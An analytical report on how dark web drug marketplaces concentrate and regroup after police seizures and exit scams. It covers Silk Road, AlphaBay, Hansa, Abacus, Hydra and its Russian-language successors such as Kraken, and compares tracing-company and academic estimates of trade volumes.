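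In *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023), Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues calculated the monthly revenue shares of 31 marketplaces from 2011 to 2021. Only Silk Road, AlphaBay and the Russian-language site Hydra consistently held more than 60%. For about two years after Silk Road closed, no site was dominant by this measure. Users can find a new marketplace in days, but a dominant hub may take much longer to form.

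| Marketplace | Years | How it ended | Where trade went next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2011–2013 | The FBI closed it | Silk Road 2.0, Agora, Evolution and others |
| AlphaBay | 2014–2017 | The FBI and its partners closed it | Hansa, then Dream |
| Hansa | until July 2017 | Dutch police ran it in secret, then closed it | Dream |
| Dream | 2013–2019 | Its operators closed it | Empire and others |
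| Empire | 2018–2020 | It went offline, and users suspected an exit scam | White House Market and others |
| Archetyp | 2020–June 2025 | Police closed it | Abacus and TorZon |
| Abacus | 2021–July 2025 | Probable exit scam | TorZon and DrugHub were among the likely successors |

Recent hubs have been smaller. Empire handled more than $430 million in about two and a half years, or roughly $170 million a year. Archetyp had about 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users, according to Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025), a statement by the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The site handled at least €250 million in drug sales in just over five years, or about €50 million a year.

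Abacus probably had sales of $80 million to $105 million a year, but this figure is less certain. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* counted nearly $100 million in bitcoin sales. It then assumed that Monero, which is harder to trace, accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of all sales, which gives a total of $300 million to $400 million over the site's life.

### Where users go when a marketplace closes

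The most thorough evidence on regrouping comes from *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020), which covers 31 marketplaces, all but two in English, between June 2011 and July 2019. The data include 133 million bitcoin transactions among more than 38 million users, about 8.4 million of whom had dealt directly with a marketplace.

Twenty-four of the marketplaces closed during the period. Twelve ended in exit scams, police raided nine, and administrators closed three voluntarily. ElBahrawy and colleagues call all 24 closures unexpected, though that word fits the three voluntary ones less well. On these figures, theft by operators closed more marketplaces than police action did.

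To measure how quickly trade recovered, one study added up the volume on all marketplaces and compared a short-term average with a longer-term one, a method stock traders use to detect changes in trend. Total volume fell after each closure and recovered within 9 days on average, with a median of 3, so recovery took much longer after a few closures than after the rest. The average also includes small sites whose loss barely affected the total, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the largest marketplace closes.

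Dittus (2017), in *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?*, estimated weekly sales from buyers' reviews and found that total trade returned to its earlier level less than a month after AlphaBay closed in July 2017. Reviews lag behind sales by days or weeks, so the exact timing is uncertain. But the estimate doesn't depend on tracing payments, which makes it a useful check on the bitcoin studies.

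ElBahrawy and colleagues counted users as migrants if, after their marketplace closed, they started trading on another that was already open. People who had used both sites before the closure did not count as migrants to the second, even if they moved all their trade there, so the definition leaves out those who were best prepared for a closure.

The users who moved were the heavier ones. A typical user who moved had exchanged about $3,883 in bitcoin in total with other users in the data, ten times as much as a typical user who didn't. About 38% of all users had made only one transaction, so many of the people who disappeared after a closure would probably have stopped anyway. To allow for this, ElBahrawy and colleagues counted only the users active each day who had also been active in the week before. Five days after a typical closure, this count was 85% of its level on the day the site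 closed.

In the first week after a marketplace closed, an average of 66.1% (±16.1) of the users who moved went to the same marketplace, and only 4% moved to several at once. The top destination's share of all trade was much lower, though in the median case it more than doubled within about six days, to 27%. The second choice's share rose from 5% to 8.7%. A typical closure therefore strengthened the leading marketplace but did not bring it close to a monopoly.

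ElBahrawy and colleagues also tested whether migrants chose at random, meaning that after each closure they were equally likely to move to any marketplace still open. If one closure left four sites open and another left ten, the largest site would then be the top destination with probability 1/4 the first time and 1/10 the second, or 17.5% on average. Averaging over all the closures in the same way gives the expected figure for the largest site, the second largest and so on.

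The real choices differed significantly from this benchmark. The largest marketplace by volume was the top destination 41% of the time, excluding a large Russian-language site that English speakers seldom joined. The top destination was also always among the three open sites that already shared the most users with the closed one. It ranked first on this measure 36.4% of the time, second 31.8% and third 31.8%.

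These percentages match counts out of 22 closures, so the largest marketplace was the main destination after about 9 of them. Migrating users tend to gather, but a marketplace's size alone is a weak guide to where they will go.

The result shows that users didn't choose sites at random. ElBahrawy and colleagues describe this as coordination, but users would have produced the same pattern without any agreement if each had looked at the same directory and picked a busy site.

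Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, in *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, offer some evidence that users also follow one another. They tracked 979 vendor names on 17 marketplaces for stolen data over about twelve weeks in 2020 and 2021, a period that included the seizure of DarkMarket, a large site. Both before and after the seizure, vendors tended to move between marketplaces along routes that others had already taken. The vendors sold stolen cards and identity documents, but many of the sites they used also sold drugs.

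Ouellet and colleagues also draw on a 2020 study in which the sociologist Isak Ladegaard found that many marketplaces began verifying vendors' identities after a major crackdown. This let vendors carry their reputations from site to site. In the earlier model, this lowers *L*, the loss a vendor suffers when a hub falls, which makes joining the largest hub safer.

Chainalysis, the tracing company, supplied the grouped and labelled bitcoin addresses, and three of the six researchers on the 2019 preprint by ElBahrawy and colleagues listed it as an affiliation. The company profits from a reputation for being able to follow users of these marketplaces. In the test described earlier, its labels were rarely wrong but often incomplete. A "user" in this data is a group of addresses, so someone who takes up a new wallet after a raid looks like one user quitting and another arriving. The 85% therefore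 probably understates how many people stayed.

### How police turned Hansa into a trap

In Operation Bayonet in 2017, the FBI and the Dutch police set out to exploit regrouping. A year-long Dutch investigation, prompted by a tip about the location of Hansa's server, had ended with the arrest of the site's administrators in Germany. The Dutch police then secretly took over Hansa and ran it for 27 days. In early July, while they were running it, the FBI took AlphaBay offline. AlphaBay's alleged administrator, Alexandre Cazes, was arrested in Thailand, but the FBI kept quiet about its role. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where Dittus found that weekly trade more than doubled.

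The Dutch police had switched off the encryption of private messages, so they could read the street addresses that buyers sent to vendors. On 20 July they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied the operation's effect on Dream, which became the leading marketplace. They had collected its forum's user list daily since January 2014. Daily registrations rose from about 20 before the operation to more than 60 afterwards, with up to 180 on some days. Dream's user base nearly doubled in 2017 to almost 20,000, still far short of AlphaBay's, which the US Attorney General had put at more than 200,000 buyers and 40,000 vendors.

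Van Wegberg and Verburgh then looked up the 220 vendors who registered on Dream between 1 July and 1 September. They used Grams, a search engine that linked vendors' accounts across marketplaces by username and PGP key.

| Previous record of the 220 new vendors on Dream | Share |
|---|---|
| Had sold on AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% |
| Had sold on Hansa only | 2% |
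| No earlier record | 40% |

The paper's text gives the AlphaBay share as 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 vendors with a known past are both consistent with 50%. Two-thirds of those vendors kept the same username and key. The rest changed one or both, but the researchers could still connect them to their old accounts.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspected that many of the vendors with no record were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities. The number of vendors with no record kept rising after the police revealed that they had run Hansa, while arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off. Starting again costs vendors money, since Eschenbaum and Liebert found that vendors who lost their ratings needed about three months to get back to full prices.

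The evidence is suggestive at best. Some of the vendors without a record may have been beginners attracted by Dream's new customers. AlphaBay's vendors had had more than two weeks to settle elsewhere, which could explain why fewer of them arrived in late July. Hansa was a small site before the operation, so few vendors would have come from it anyway. The data also end about six weeks after the announcement.

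In the earlier model, *k* measures how much faster the danger rises as a hub attracts more users. Operation Bayonet raised *k* because the site displaced users were moving to turned out to be the most dangerous one. Even so, buyers moved to the next large marketplace.

Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues studied the longer term, classifying bitcoin users as sellers or buyers by how much money they received, how often and from how many payments. The number of buyers fell after Bayonet but soon recovered, while the number of sellers recovered more slowly. Until early 2016, over 20% of sellers were active on two or more marketplaces at once. The number of these sellers had fallen by 99% by the end of March 2018 and was still very low in early 2021.

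This may be a lasting effect of the operation. But vendors who started using a separate wallet for each site or switched to Monero would also have disappeared from the count. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the classification against the true list of sellers.

### Trade that bypasses the marketplace

Buyers and vendors who meet on a marketplace can later deal directly, avoiding the commission and the risk that the operators will steal their money. Nadini, Bracci and colleagues tried to measure this trade in *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021), using 31 million bitcoin transactions among users of 40 marketplaces. Over about ten years, users sent $3.8 billion to the marketplaces and $30 billion to one another.

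The $30 billion is a poor estimate of direct drug sales, because the data don't show what a payment was for. Two people who once bought cannabis on the same site might be trading bitcoin or repaying a loan. Nadini and colleagues therefore looked for pairs who dealt with each other persistently, and found 137,667 that had exchanged $1.5 billion in total. About 37,000 of the users in these pairs seemed to have met their partner on a marketplace, because both were already active there before their first direct payment. They exchanged $417 million, about 11% of what all users sent to the marketplaces.

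These relationships outlasted the sites where they began. Nadini and colleagues examined 33 closures and found that payments between casual pairs dropped sharply, while those between persistent pairs barely changed. So after each closure, some trade no longer needs a hub. But new pairs still need a place to meet, and users were more likely to find a lasting partner on a large marketplace.

Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that direct trade between buyers and sellers grew after Operation Bayonet, while marketplace trade fell. The median income of sellers who dealt only directly rose almost sixfold by early 2021, though they remained the lowest earners for most of the period. The median income of sellers who also used marketplaces fell by between 47% and 78% at first but later rose above its earlier level. They inferred that the marketplaces are resilient mainly because demand from buyers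 persists.

These findings are not fully independent, because the three bitcoin studies all use Chainalysis data and share several authors. The studies also miss payments in Monero, which many vendors adopted in these years.

### A marketplace with no operator

A marketplace with no operator or central server is an obvious remedy for theft by operators and server seizures by police. Programmers began work on one in 2014, after the FBI closed Silk Road. Their prototype, DarkMarket (unrelated to the later site of that name), became OpenBazaar, whose developers soon turned it towards legal trade. Their company, OB1, raised $9.25 million from investors.

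Arps and Christin's *Open Market or Ghost Town?* describes how OpenBazaar worked. Each participant installed a program, and the participants' computers together stored the listings in a distributed hash table like BitTorrent's. A buyer could pay the vendor directly or choose a listing with a moderator, a volunteer who helped control the payment and settled disputes for a small fee. The vendor decided which moderators to accept.

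Arps and Christin sent a program through the network several times a day from June 2018 to September 2019. They found 6,651 participants, but more than half appeared for a day or less, and only about 80 were online on an average day. They also found 24,379 listings from 1,421 sellers, only 167 of whom had a recorded sale.

Recorded sales came to about $217,000 over the whole period. One vendor accounted for 60% of this, partly through three reviews of a kilogram of cocaine priced at $36,000. His reviews came close together and said little, so Arps and Christin concluded that most were fake and excluded him. That left about $86,000, more than three-quarters of it from drugs, although most of the listings seemed legal. Buyers did not have to leave reviews, so true sales were higher, but AlphaBay and Silk Road had each handled hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

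Arps and Christin suggest several possible reasons why the decentralised marketplace failed but could not separate their effects. Users may not have wanted such a marketplace, the software was harder to learn, and it lacked built-in privacy. Nearly a fifth of the participants who used Tor had revealed their real internet address at some point.

OpenBazaar's lack of an operator caused other weaknesses. Nobody could ban a vendor for fake reviews, and buyers had to accept moderators the vendor had picked. Users still needed a search engine, and the default one, run by the company OB1, left out drugs. OpenBazaar had therefore spread out the storage of listings but left search to one company, which had no interest in serving the customers with the strongest demand.

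OpenBazaar closed after nearly using up its investors' money and running for a time on donations, according to CoinDesk's *OpenBazaar co-founder explains why Web 3's answer to eBay folded its tents*. It is only one case, and its developers were not trying to serve the drug trade. A decentralised marketplace built for drug dealers might do better, but it would still need some way to exclude cheats.

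### Operators who leave at the top

The operators of a leading marketplace may end the regrouping themselves by closing it. Police tend to go after the largest sites, so an operator who has already made a fortune may prefer to stop. According to TRM Labs, the administrators of Agora, White House Market and ASAP closed their sites voluntarily while those sites were at the top, and police have not caught any of them. TRM Labs says the people who stole from Evolution's users also remain free.

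Leaving early doesn't reliably protect a market's operators from prosecution, though. Empire went offline in 2020, and US prosecutors later charged both its creators. One of them, Raheim Hamilton, agreed to forfeit about 1,230 bitcoin and received a 40-year sentence in October 2026.

An operator could instead stay in business and limit growth. TRM Labs thinks that Abacus's successors must choose between growth and self-preservation, but it names no site that has turned users away. There is therefore much less evidence that Western operators deliberately stay small than that they retire early. When operators retire, their users regroup much as they do after a raid. When ASAP closed in July 2023, Abacus's volume rose 20% from the month before. Abacus's share of sales among Western marketplaces that accept bitcoin rose from 10% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, then passed 70% in 2024, the year police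 closed another rival, Incognito. These shares exclude marketplaces that took only Monero, such as Archetyp.

Archetyp's closure on 16 June 2025 shows how quickly vendors can now regroup. According to *An archetypal drug market*, a study by the organised crime research group Global Initiative, vendors were back on forums within hours, offering buyers proof of their identity. Archetyp had encouraged vendors to bring their reputations from earlier sites by signing messages with their PGP keys. After the closure, many vendors went first to Abacus and TorZon.

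Abacus had its best month in June 2025, with $6.3 million in sales. Late that month, users began to report trouble withdrawing their money. The administrator, who called himself Vito, blamed the rush of users from Archetyp and an attack that was flooding the site with traffic. Few believed him, and average daily deposits fell from $230,000 to $13,000. The site disappeared in early July.

TRM Labs thinks the operators ran off with the money, perhaps because they had watched police close Archetyp and did not want to be next. If so, the regrouping helped to end the hub by giving the operators more money to take just as they could expect less time in business. TRM Labs does not rule out a secret police seizure. In some earlier cases, such as Nemesis, an official notice appeared months after the site went offline, so some closures that older counts list as exit scams may have been police operations.

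TRM Labs listed TorZon, DrugHub and MGM Grand as possible successors, and described most new Western sites as careless projects that aimed to make quick money and vanish. It also thought police pressure was pushing users towards vendors' own shops and Telegram. However, its 2025 figures, mentioned earlier, show recorded sales through vendors' shops falling while marketplaces grew.

Europol's 2026 assessment of online crime describes another kind of dispersal, in which marketplaces are splitting into platforms that each specialise in one kind of crime (reported in Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). This would reduce any one site's share of online crime as a whole, but each trade could still have its own hub.

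### Arresting the vendors and buyers

Police have increasingly gone after the people who use marketplaces. A first operation against individual vendors in 2018 led to 35 arrests, and a larger one in 2020 led to 179. Operation RapTor, which Europol announced in May 2025, led to 270 arrests in ten countries, according to European Newsroom's *EU police agency coordinates international raid on dark web*.

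Operation TorNado ran from then until October 2026, and officials announced the results in November. Police in 14 countries arrested 354 people, including 132 in the United States, 59 in Britain and 45 in Hungary. American officers seized more than 4.8 tonnes of drugs, and European officers seized nearly a tonne. Investigators targeted people who had traded on Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door, all of which were already offline, as well as vendors on forums, private shops and messaging services.

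TRM Labs argues that arresting vendors disrupts the trade more than closing a site, because vendors who are still free can move to another marketplace. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that 5% of sellers received 81% of the money, so in principle a few hundred well-chosen arrests could remove a large share of supply. It's unclear whether other vendors would quickly replace those arrested. Tuoi Tre News' *Global police crackdown on dark web nets 350 arrests* (2026) reports that Europol itself said the marketplaces "continue to adapt despite takedowns", and Europol's arrest and seizure figures don't measure the effect on sales.

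Vendors also face a much greater risk than buyers. The 354 people would have made up 11% of Archetyp's 3,200 vendors if all of them had sold there, but less than 0.1% of its 600,000 users if all had been ordinary users. Vendors have a growing reason to avoid large sites, whose records can incriminate them long after the sites close. Buyers have much less reason to stay away, and vendors who want to sell to them have to use the same sites.

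## Hydra and the Russian-language marketplaces that replaced it

Buyers and vendors in Russia and other former Soviet countries use their own marketplaces, which handle far more money than English-language ones. TRM Labs traced $1.6 billion to Russian-language drug marketplaces in 2025 and about $60 million to Western ones. The Western figure leaves out Monero, which many Western sites prefer, so the true gap is smaller. Hydra was the largest of the Russian-language sites and came closer to a monopoly than any English-language marketplace has. German police seized its servers in April 2022.

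Hydra had itself replaced an earlier hub, the Russian Anonymous Marketplace (RAMP). RAMP opened in 2012 as a forum where dealers paid to advertise and mostly settled deals with buyers directly. Hydra opened in 2015 with automated shops, where a buyer could pay and collect without talking to anyone. RAMP went offline in the summer of 2017 after repeated attacks flooded it with traffic, and users blamed some of the attacks on Hydra. Russia's Interior Ministry later claimed credit for closing it. RAMP's vendors largely moved to Hydra. The attacks, the police and Hydra's better software may each have contributed, but there is too little evidence to separate their effects.

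### What Hydra supplied

While English-language vendors send parcels by post, Hydra's vendors used dead drops, known in Russian as *klad* ("treasure"). A courier hid a small packet in a public place, photographed the spot and noted its coordinates. The buyer chose a city on the site, paid in bitcoin and received the coordinates and photograph. Dead drops avoid the post, where customs and police can intercept parcels, and the buyer can often collect within hours.

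Dead drops also strengthen the network effect. A buyer in Perm can't use a packet hidden in Kazan, so buyers need a marketplace with stock in their own city. Hidden packets can also be stolen, so vendors want a site with enough local buyers to sell them quickly. Soshnikov (2024), in *Association of Drugs for Sale on the Internet and Official Health Indicators*, copied Hydra's listings repeatedly during 2019 and found 3,045 sellers with 58,563 listings across Russia's 85 regions, or about 690 listings per region. That count covers only portions of five grams or less. Soshnikov's estimate that at least 124 kilograms circulated daily seems to measure the stock on offer rather than sales, since it comes from snapshots of the listings.

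The system needed many workers, and Hydra had job boards to recruit them. The Block's *Exploring Hydra, the post-Soviet black market* (2021), by a reporter who explored the site, describes advertisements for a "School of Kladmen" that trained couriers. One vendor paid 2,000 rubles, then about $27, for hiding ten grams of mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant. Reuter's argument that every employee is a possible informant applies to these couriers, but they worked for vendors and knew little about the people who ran the site.

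Hydra controlled its vendors more tightly than most Western sites do. It charged them a commission at a rate that depended on their revenue. They had to keep more than 90% of their customer reviews positive and submit their products for laboratory purity tests. New vendors could not withdraw any bitcoin until they had completed 50 sales, which made it harder to profit from cheating customers and more expensive for investigators to pose as vendors.

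Moderators ruled on disputes, but dead drops make disputes harder to judge. A buyer who reports an empty hiding place may be lying, or the vendor, the courier or a passing thief may have taken the packet. Thieves who search for other people's packets are common enough to have a nickname, "seagulls". TRM Labs reports that some vendors hire enforcers, called "athletes" or "sportsmen", to watch the drop areas and threaten or beat suspected thieves. Escrow and reviews can therefore replace only part of what courts and police do.

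Hydra also let criminals turn bitcoin into spendable money. Buyers could pay through links to Russian payment services such as Qiwi, and some sellers exchanged bitcoin for rubles, in some cases delivering the cash by dead drop. Hydra's escrow system pooled everyone's deposits, which made the money hard to trace. TRM Labs' *The First Crypto War* (2023) explains that a user who withdraws money from such a site receives different coins from the ones she deposited. A larger pool hides each deposit better, so launderers, like drug buyers, gained from joining the biggest site. The hackers behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, apparently used Hydra to cash out some of their ransom.

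### The seizure of April 2022

Hydra's sales were about €1.23 billion in 2020. In 2022, before it closed, it received 93.3% of the money going to darknet markets worldwide, including "fraud shops" that sell stolen card data, according to Chainalysis's *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users*. The figure counts only traceable payments, so it omits Western trade in Monero and somewhat overstates Hydra's lead.

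On 5 April 2022, prosecutors in Frankfurt and Germany's federal police, working with the United States and Estonia, seized Hydra's servers and more than €23 million in bitcoin. Russia sheltered Hydra's operators, but the site depended on servers in Germany, where police could seize them. The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned Hydra and Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that handled some of Hydra's money. Nobody seized Garantex's servers, and its trading volume more than doubled, from $7.76 billion to $18.36 billion in the year to February 2023.

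Average daily revenue across all darknet markets fell 89%, from $4.2 million just before Hydra's closure to $447,000 immediately after it. If Hydra's share was still 93.3% at the end, its rivals together had been taking about $280,000 a day, and they picked up only about $170,000 of the $3.9 million a day that Hydra lost. The seizure at first stopped most of the traceable trade, though some buyers and vendors went on dealing face to face or through messaging apps.

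### Who led after Hydra

The survivors still regrouped quickly. OMG!OMG! had opened in July 2020 but handled so little money that it looked more like a private operation than a marketplace. Its deposits jumped almost as soon as Hydra closed, and more than half of this first money came from people who had dealt with Hydra. On 23 April, eighteen days after the seizure, its share of all darknet market revenue peaked at 65.2%. Chainalysis also describes it as holding "close to 100%" of the market in its first 50 days, which contradicts that peak. The higher figure may refer to former Hydra users, who dealt almost exclusively with OMG!OMG! in those weeks.

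Trade regrouped far more completely than it did after the closures of mostly English-language markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied. Chainalysis suspects that some of Hydra's administrators were involved in OMG!OMG! but has no definite evidence. OMG!OMG! offered dead drops in the same way as Hydra, and its main wallets sent money to deposit addresses at a Russian exchange that Hydra had also used.

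OMG!OMG! lost its lead over the summer of 2022 as Mega and Blacksprut gained on it, and Blacksprut reached a 68.5% share that autumn. Several of the contenders had already been running their software for years while Hydra dominated the market. Mega dates from 2016 and Solaris from 2015.

Mega was ahead by March 2023, when it received nearly $40 million, compared with about $20 million for Blacksprut and $10 million for Kraken, according to TRM Labs figures in *Crypto, Cash-outs, and Closures* (2023), a study by the security company Flashpoint. Vendors were still spread widely, with 5,755 listings on OMG!OMG!, the most of any site, and 5,030 on Mega. Buyers had settled on a favourite sooner than vendors, who lose little by keeping a shop on several sites.

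Kraken opened in 2022 and is unrelated to the legal cryptocurrency exchange of that name. It copied the style of Hydra's logo and claimed to be a project of Hydra's former administrators, but Flashpoint found no evidence of this. Some torrent sites had borrowed closed rivals' reputations in the same way. Chainalysis put Kraken's 2024 revenue at $737 million. Cryptonews' *Russia’s ‘Kraken’ Darknet Market Crypto Sales Soar 68% as Global Trade Falls* reports that this was 68% more than in 2023, while revenue across all darknet markets fell by 15% to just over $2 billion. Kraken therefore had a little over a third of the worldwide total.

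| Period | Largest marketplace | Its size |
|---|---|---|
| January to early April 2022 | Hydra | 93.3% of all darknet market revenue |
| 23 April 2022 | OMG!OMG! | 65.2% of all darknet market revenue |
| Autumn 2022 | Blacksprut | 68.5% of all darknet market revenue |
| March 2023 | Mega | nearly $40 million in the month, twice Blacksprut's revenue |
| 2024 | Kraken | $737 million, a little over a third of all darknet market revenue |
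| January to September 2025 | Kraken | about 70% of money received by five Russian-language sites |

The usual version of the figure in the last row is misleading because it counts most of the money twice. Whale Alert's *Russian darknet markets moved $1.9B in Bitcoin* (2025) credits Kraken with about $1.3 billion of the $1.9 billion that five Russian-language marketplaces handled in those months. These numbers come from the tracing company Global Ledger, which added the money entering each site to the money leaving it. Global Ledger's *Top Russian Darknet Markets* gives the two flows separately, with Kraken receiving about $641 million and sending out $668 million. The five sites together received about $912 million, so Kraken's share of incoming money was 70%, and its share of outgoing money was almost the same.

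The dollar amounts are also approximate, because Global Ledger seems to have converted the bitcoin at the price on the day of its research rather than on the day of each payment. This hardly affects the shares. The Herfindahl index is about 0.54 for the five sites and at least 0.87 for Hydra's market, since Hydra's 93.3% share alone contributes that much. The two figures cover different sets of sites, and the first leaves out smaller rivals, but by either measure Kraken had not reached Hydra's position.

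A later ranking from the same company contradicts this one. *What Are the Top 5 Darknet Markets in 2026?* (Arashkevich, 2026), published on Global Ledger's site in March, names Blacksprut the largest Russian-language marketplace, with about 2,324 bitcoin received in 2025, and omits Kraken without explanation. Yet Global Ledger had already counted 5,627 bitcoin going into Kraken by September 2025, more than twice Blacksprut's total for the whole year, so Kraken would have ranked first.

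The figures for Mega are also hard to reconcile. Global Ledger counted 304 bitcoin received by 10 September 2025 and about 1,086 for the full year, which would mean that Mega's monthly receipts rose almost sixfold after the first count. OMG!OMG! and Blacksprut show no such jump. Mega's receipts may have risen sharply in the autumn, but Global Ledger may equally have found addresses that it had missed before.

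### Attacks by rivals

In June 2022, a flooding attack hit OMG!OMG!, and Chainalysis thinks this probably drove vendors and customers to Mega and Blacksprut. Someone hacked Blacksprut in late November, and its market share fell from the peak it had reached a few weeks earlier. Users had good reason to leave both sites, since OMG!OMG! was offline and Blacksprut had leaked data.

The marketplaces fought each other using hired hackers and the forums where users look for recommendations. In October 2022, an address linked to Solaris sent nearly $50,000 to KillNet, a pro-Russian hacking group. KillNet said it had attacked RuTor, a forum that supported OMG!OMG!, and that RuTor then paid it $15,000 to stop. TRM Labs found payments on the public bitcoin record that matched these claims. Kraken attacked Solaris even though both seemed to support Russia's war in Ukraine.

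Attacks don't always displace the leading site. KillNet and an allied group targeted Mega in March 2023, but Mega still took in nearly twice as much that month as its closest rival. The evidence linking the other attacks to changes of leader is mainly their timing, and nobody has compared the sites' losses with what they would have lost without the attacks. The changes still fit the earlier model. Where police do little, rivals can make the largest site the most dangerous one to join, because it has the most customers to steal.

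Sources disagree about when Solaris closed. Arashkevich writes that Kraken took it over in 2023 and it then became inaccessible. TRM Labs' *Illicit drug sales grew and expanded outside of darknet marketplaces in 2024* calls Solaris a market leader that closed in the autumn of 2024. It may have reopened between those dates, or one company may have mislabelled Solaris's payments.

### How much of the trade came back

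Chainalysis and TRM Labs seem to disagree about whether the trade as a whole shrank. According to Chainalysis, darknet market revenue fell from $3.1 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2022 and had not fully recovered by the end of the year. TRM Labs' *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* reports that twelve new Russian-language marketplaces handled about 24% more in five months than Hydra had in the first five months of 2022. But Hydra was open for only a little over three of those months.

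TRM Labs' more careful comparison, published in February 2023, found that all darknet markets together took in a quarter more from May to December 2022 than from January to April, but less in 2022 as a whole than in 2021. The later period is twice as long as the earlier one. Splitting Chainalysis's $1.5 billion in the same proportions gives about $670 million for the first four months and $830 million for the last eight, so monthly revenue would have fallen by more than a third, from about $167 million to $104 million. The successors passed the earlier total but took twice as long, so both companies can be right about 2022.

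The closure also explains only part of the fall from 2021. Revenue averaged about $8.5 million a day that year ($3.1 billion in total), but it was already down to $4.2 million a day just before the police acted. Chainalysis gives no reason for the earlier decline. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February and the closure of Bypass Shop, a large fraud shop, in March may both have contributed.

The Russian-language marketplaces took in more than $130 million in December 2022, their best month of the year, according to TRM Labs. That is about $4.2 million a day, the level Chainalysis gives for all markets just before Hydra closed. The two companies label addresses differently, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the trade needed roughly eight months to return to its level of early April, and that it had not returned to its level of 2021. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that trade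 typically recovered within a few days of a closure, but few of the sites they studied had been anywhere near as dominant as Hydra.

The companies have also disagreed about later years, sometimes about whether revenue rose or fell. TRM Labs first reported that darknet marketplaces took in more than $1.7 billion in 2024, slightly more than in 2023, while Chainalysis reported a fall to just over $2 billion. In January 2026, TRM Labs reported $1.7 billion for 2025 and called it a 20% rise, which implies only about $1.4 billion for 2024. A tracing company's later figure is rarely lower than its first, as it is here.

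Chainalysis estimates trade in 2025 at $2.6 billion, as CybersecAsia reports, and in *Dark Web* the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime cites an estimate of $2.5 billion. TRM Labs' figure of $1.7 billion may be lower partly because the estimates count different things, since Chainalysis has included fraud shops in its totals. Both companies agree that trade grew in 2025, but both of their estimates are below Chainalysis's figure for Hydra's last full year.

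### Vendors who set up their own shops

Some vendors leave marketplaces and sell from their own site or chat channel, known as a single-vendor shop. They lose the marketplace's escrow and its supply of new customers, so this suits vendors who already have a following. Chainalysis found that in 2022 these shops did well when marketplaces did badly. The shops' revenue jumped from about March, then fell between June and the end of the year as the marketplaces recovered. The jump began before Hydra was seized, so the seizure can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it.

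Flashpoint saw the same movement on Telegram, where Russian vendors set up automated shops that take orders in a chat. Sellers of laundering services found the change harder. Flashpoint counted 431 listings for cash-out services on Hydra in the eleven months before it closed, but only 280 on its five main successors combined in a similar period afterwards. Many of these sellers also took new names because Hydra's closure and the sanctions had made the old ones dangerous. Some then told customers that they had once traded on Hydra, which could help them keep the benefit of its reputation, but impostors could make the same claim.

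Later figures only partly support the idea that shops grow whenever large marketplaces shrink. In 2025 marketplaces grew while shops declined, as the idea predicts. But in 2024, by TRM Labs' first count, shop revenue rose from $289 million to over $600 million while marketplaces also grew slightly. TRM Labs has since raised its 2024 figure for shops to $2.75 billion, which makes comparisons between years doubtful. The totals also mix two regions. Nearly all marketplace revenue is Russian, while the move to private shops and chat apps started earlier and went further in the West, so the shops that grow in a given year may have no connection with the marketplaces that shrink.

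### Russia as a sanctuary

TRM Labs attributes much of the difference between Russian-language and Western marketplaces to policing. *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* says that Russian-language marketplaces try to establish monopolies, while most Western ones avoid dominance because of the pressure it brings. It notes that Russian operators often reuse payment addresses and that most of their sites accept only bitcoin, which it treats as signs that they feel safe. TRM Labs has since said that weak enforcement and widespread corruption allow operators to keep and reinvest their profits.

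Closures of Russian-language sites support this account. Only four of about twenty sites closed in 2024, and their operators tend to let users withdraw their money first, while Western operators more often steal it. No police force closed a Russian-language marketplace between Hydra's fall and the end of 2024.

The claim that Western marketplaces avoid dominance is weaker, since Silk Road, AlphaBay and Abacus each led Western trade by a wide margin for a time. Western trade also gathers on hubs, but these are smaller and don't last as long. Hydra ran for almost seven years, while AlphaBay ran for less than three. Other features of the Russian trade, especially the need for stock in every city, would favour a single large site even if the police were stricter.

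Russian courts have punished people connected with Hydra, but the press wrongly identified one of them as its founder. In December 2024, newspapers around the world reported that a court near Moscow had sentenced Hydra's founder, Stanislav Moiseyev, to life in prison. The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace* noted at the time that prosecutors had not mentioned Hydra in announcing the verdict. The link came from unnamed sources quoted by Russian news agencies. Meduza's *Alexey Baykov, co-founder of Hydra, the world’s largest online drug market* (2026) explains that Moiseyev was a leader of XTC, a large vendor on Hydra, and that his case had reached court in 2021. In December 2025, a court cut his sentence to 23 years.

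Alexey Baykov is the first of Hydra's creators publicly known to have been sentenced. Russian police arrested him in Moscow in the spring of 2024, two years after German authorities seized Hydra's servers. On 17 November 2026, a court in Perm convicted him of creating a criminal organisation, laundering money and aiding more than 500 drug offences. He had made a deal with investigators and was sentenced to 10 years; prosecutors had asked for 18. Before the verdict, an anonymous poster published confidential records from the case on the darknet and accused him of paying 600 million rubles in bribes to law enforcement officers. The accusation remains unproven.

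Meduza points out that low-level dealers commonly receive ten years. Baykov's deal explains some of the leniency, but a leading vendor still received more than twice as long a sentence as a founder of the marketplace he sold on. Vendors and couriers face these penalties whichever site they use, so the penalties give them no reason to prefer a smaller hub.

Moscow's city court has extended the detention of several moderators of WayAway, a forum that investigators connect with Kraken, the current leading marketplace. In August 2026, Kommersant's *Улетный форум* (2026) reported that investigators had added a charge of aiding drug sales to the earlier charge of taking part in a criminal organisation. The defendants say that WayAway was an entertainment forum and had nothing to do with the drug trade.

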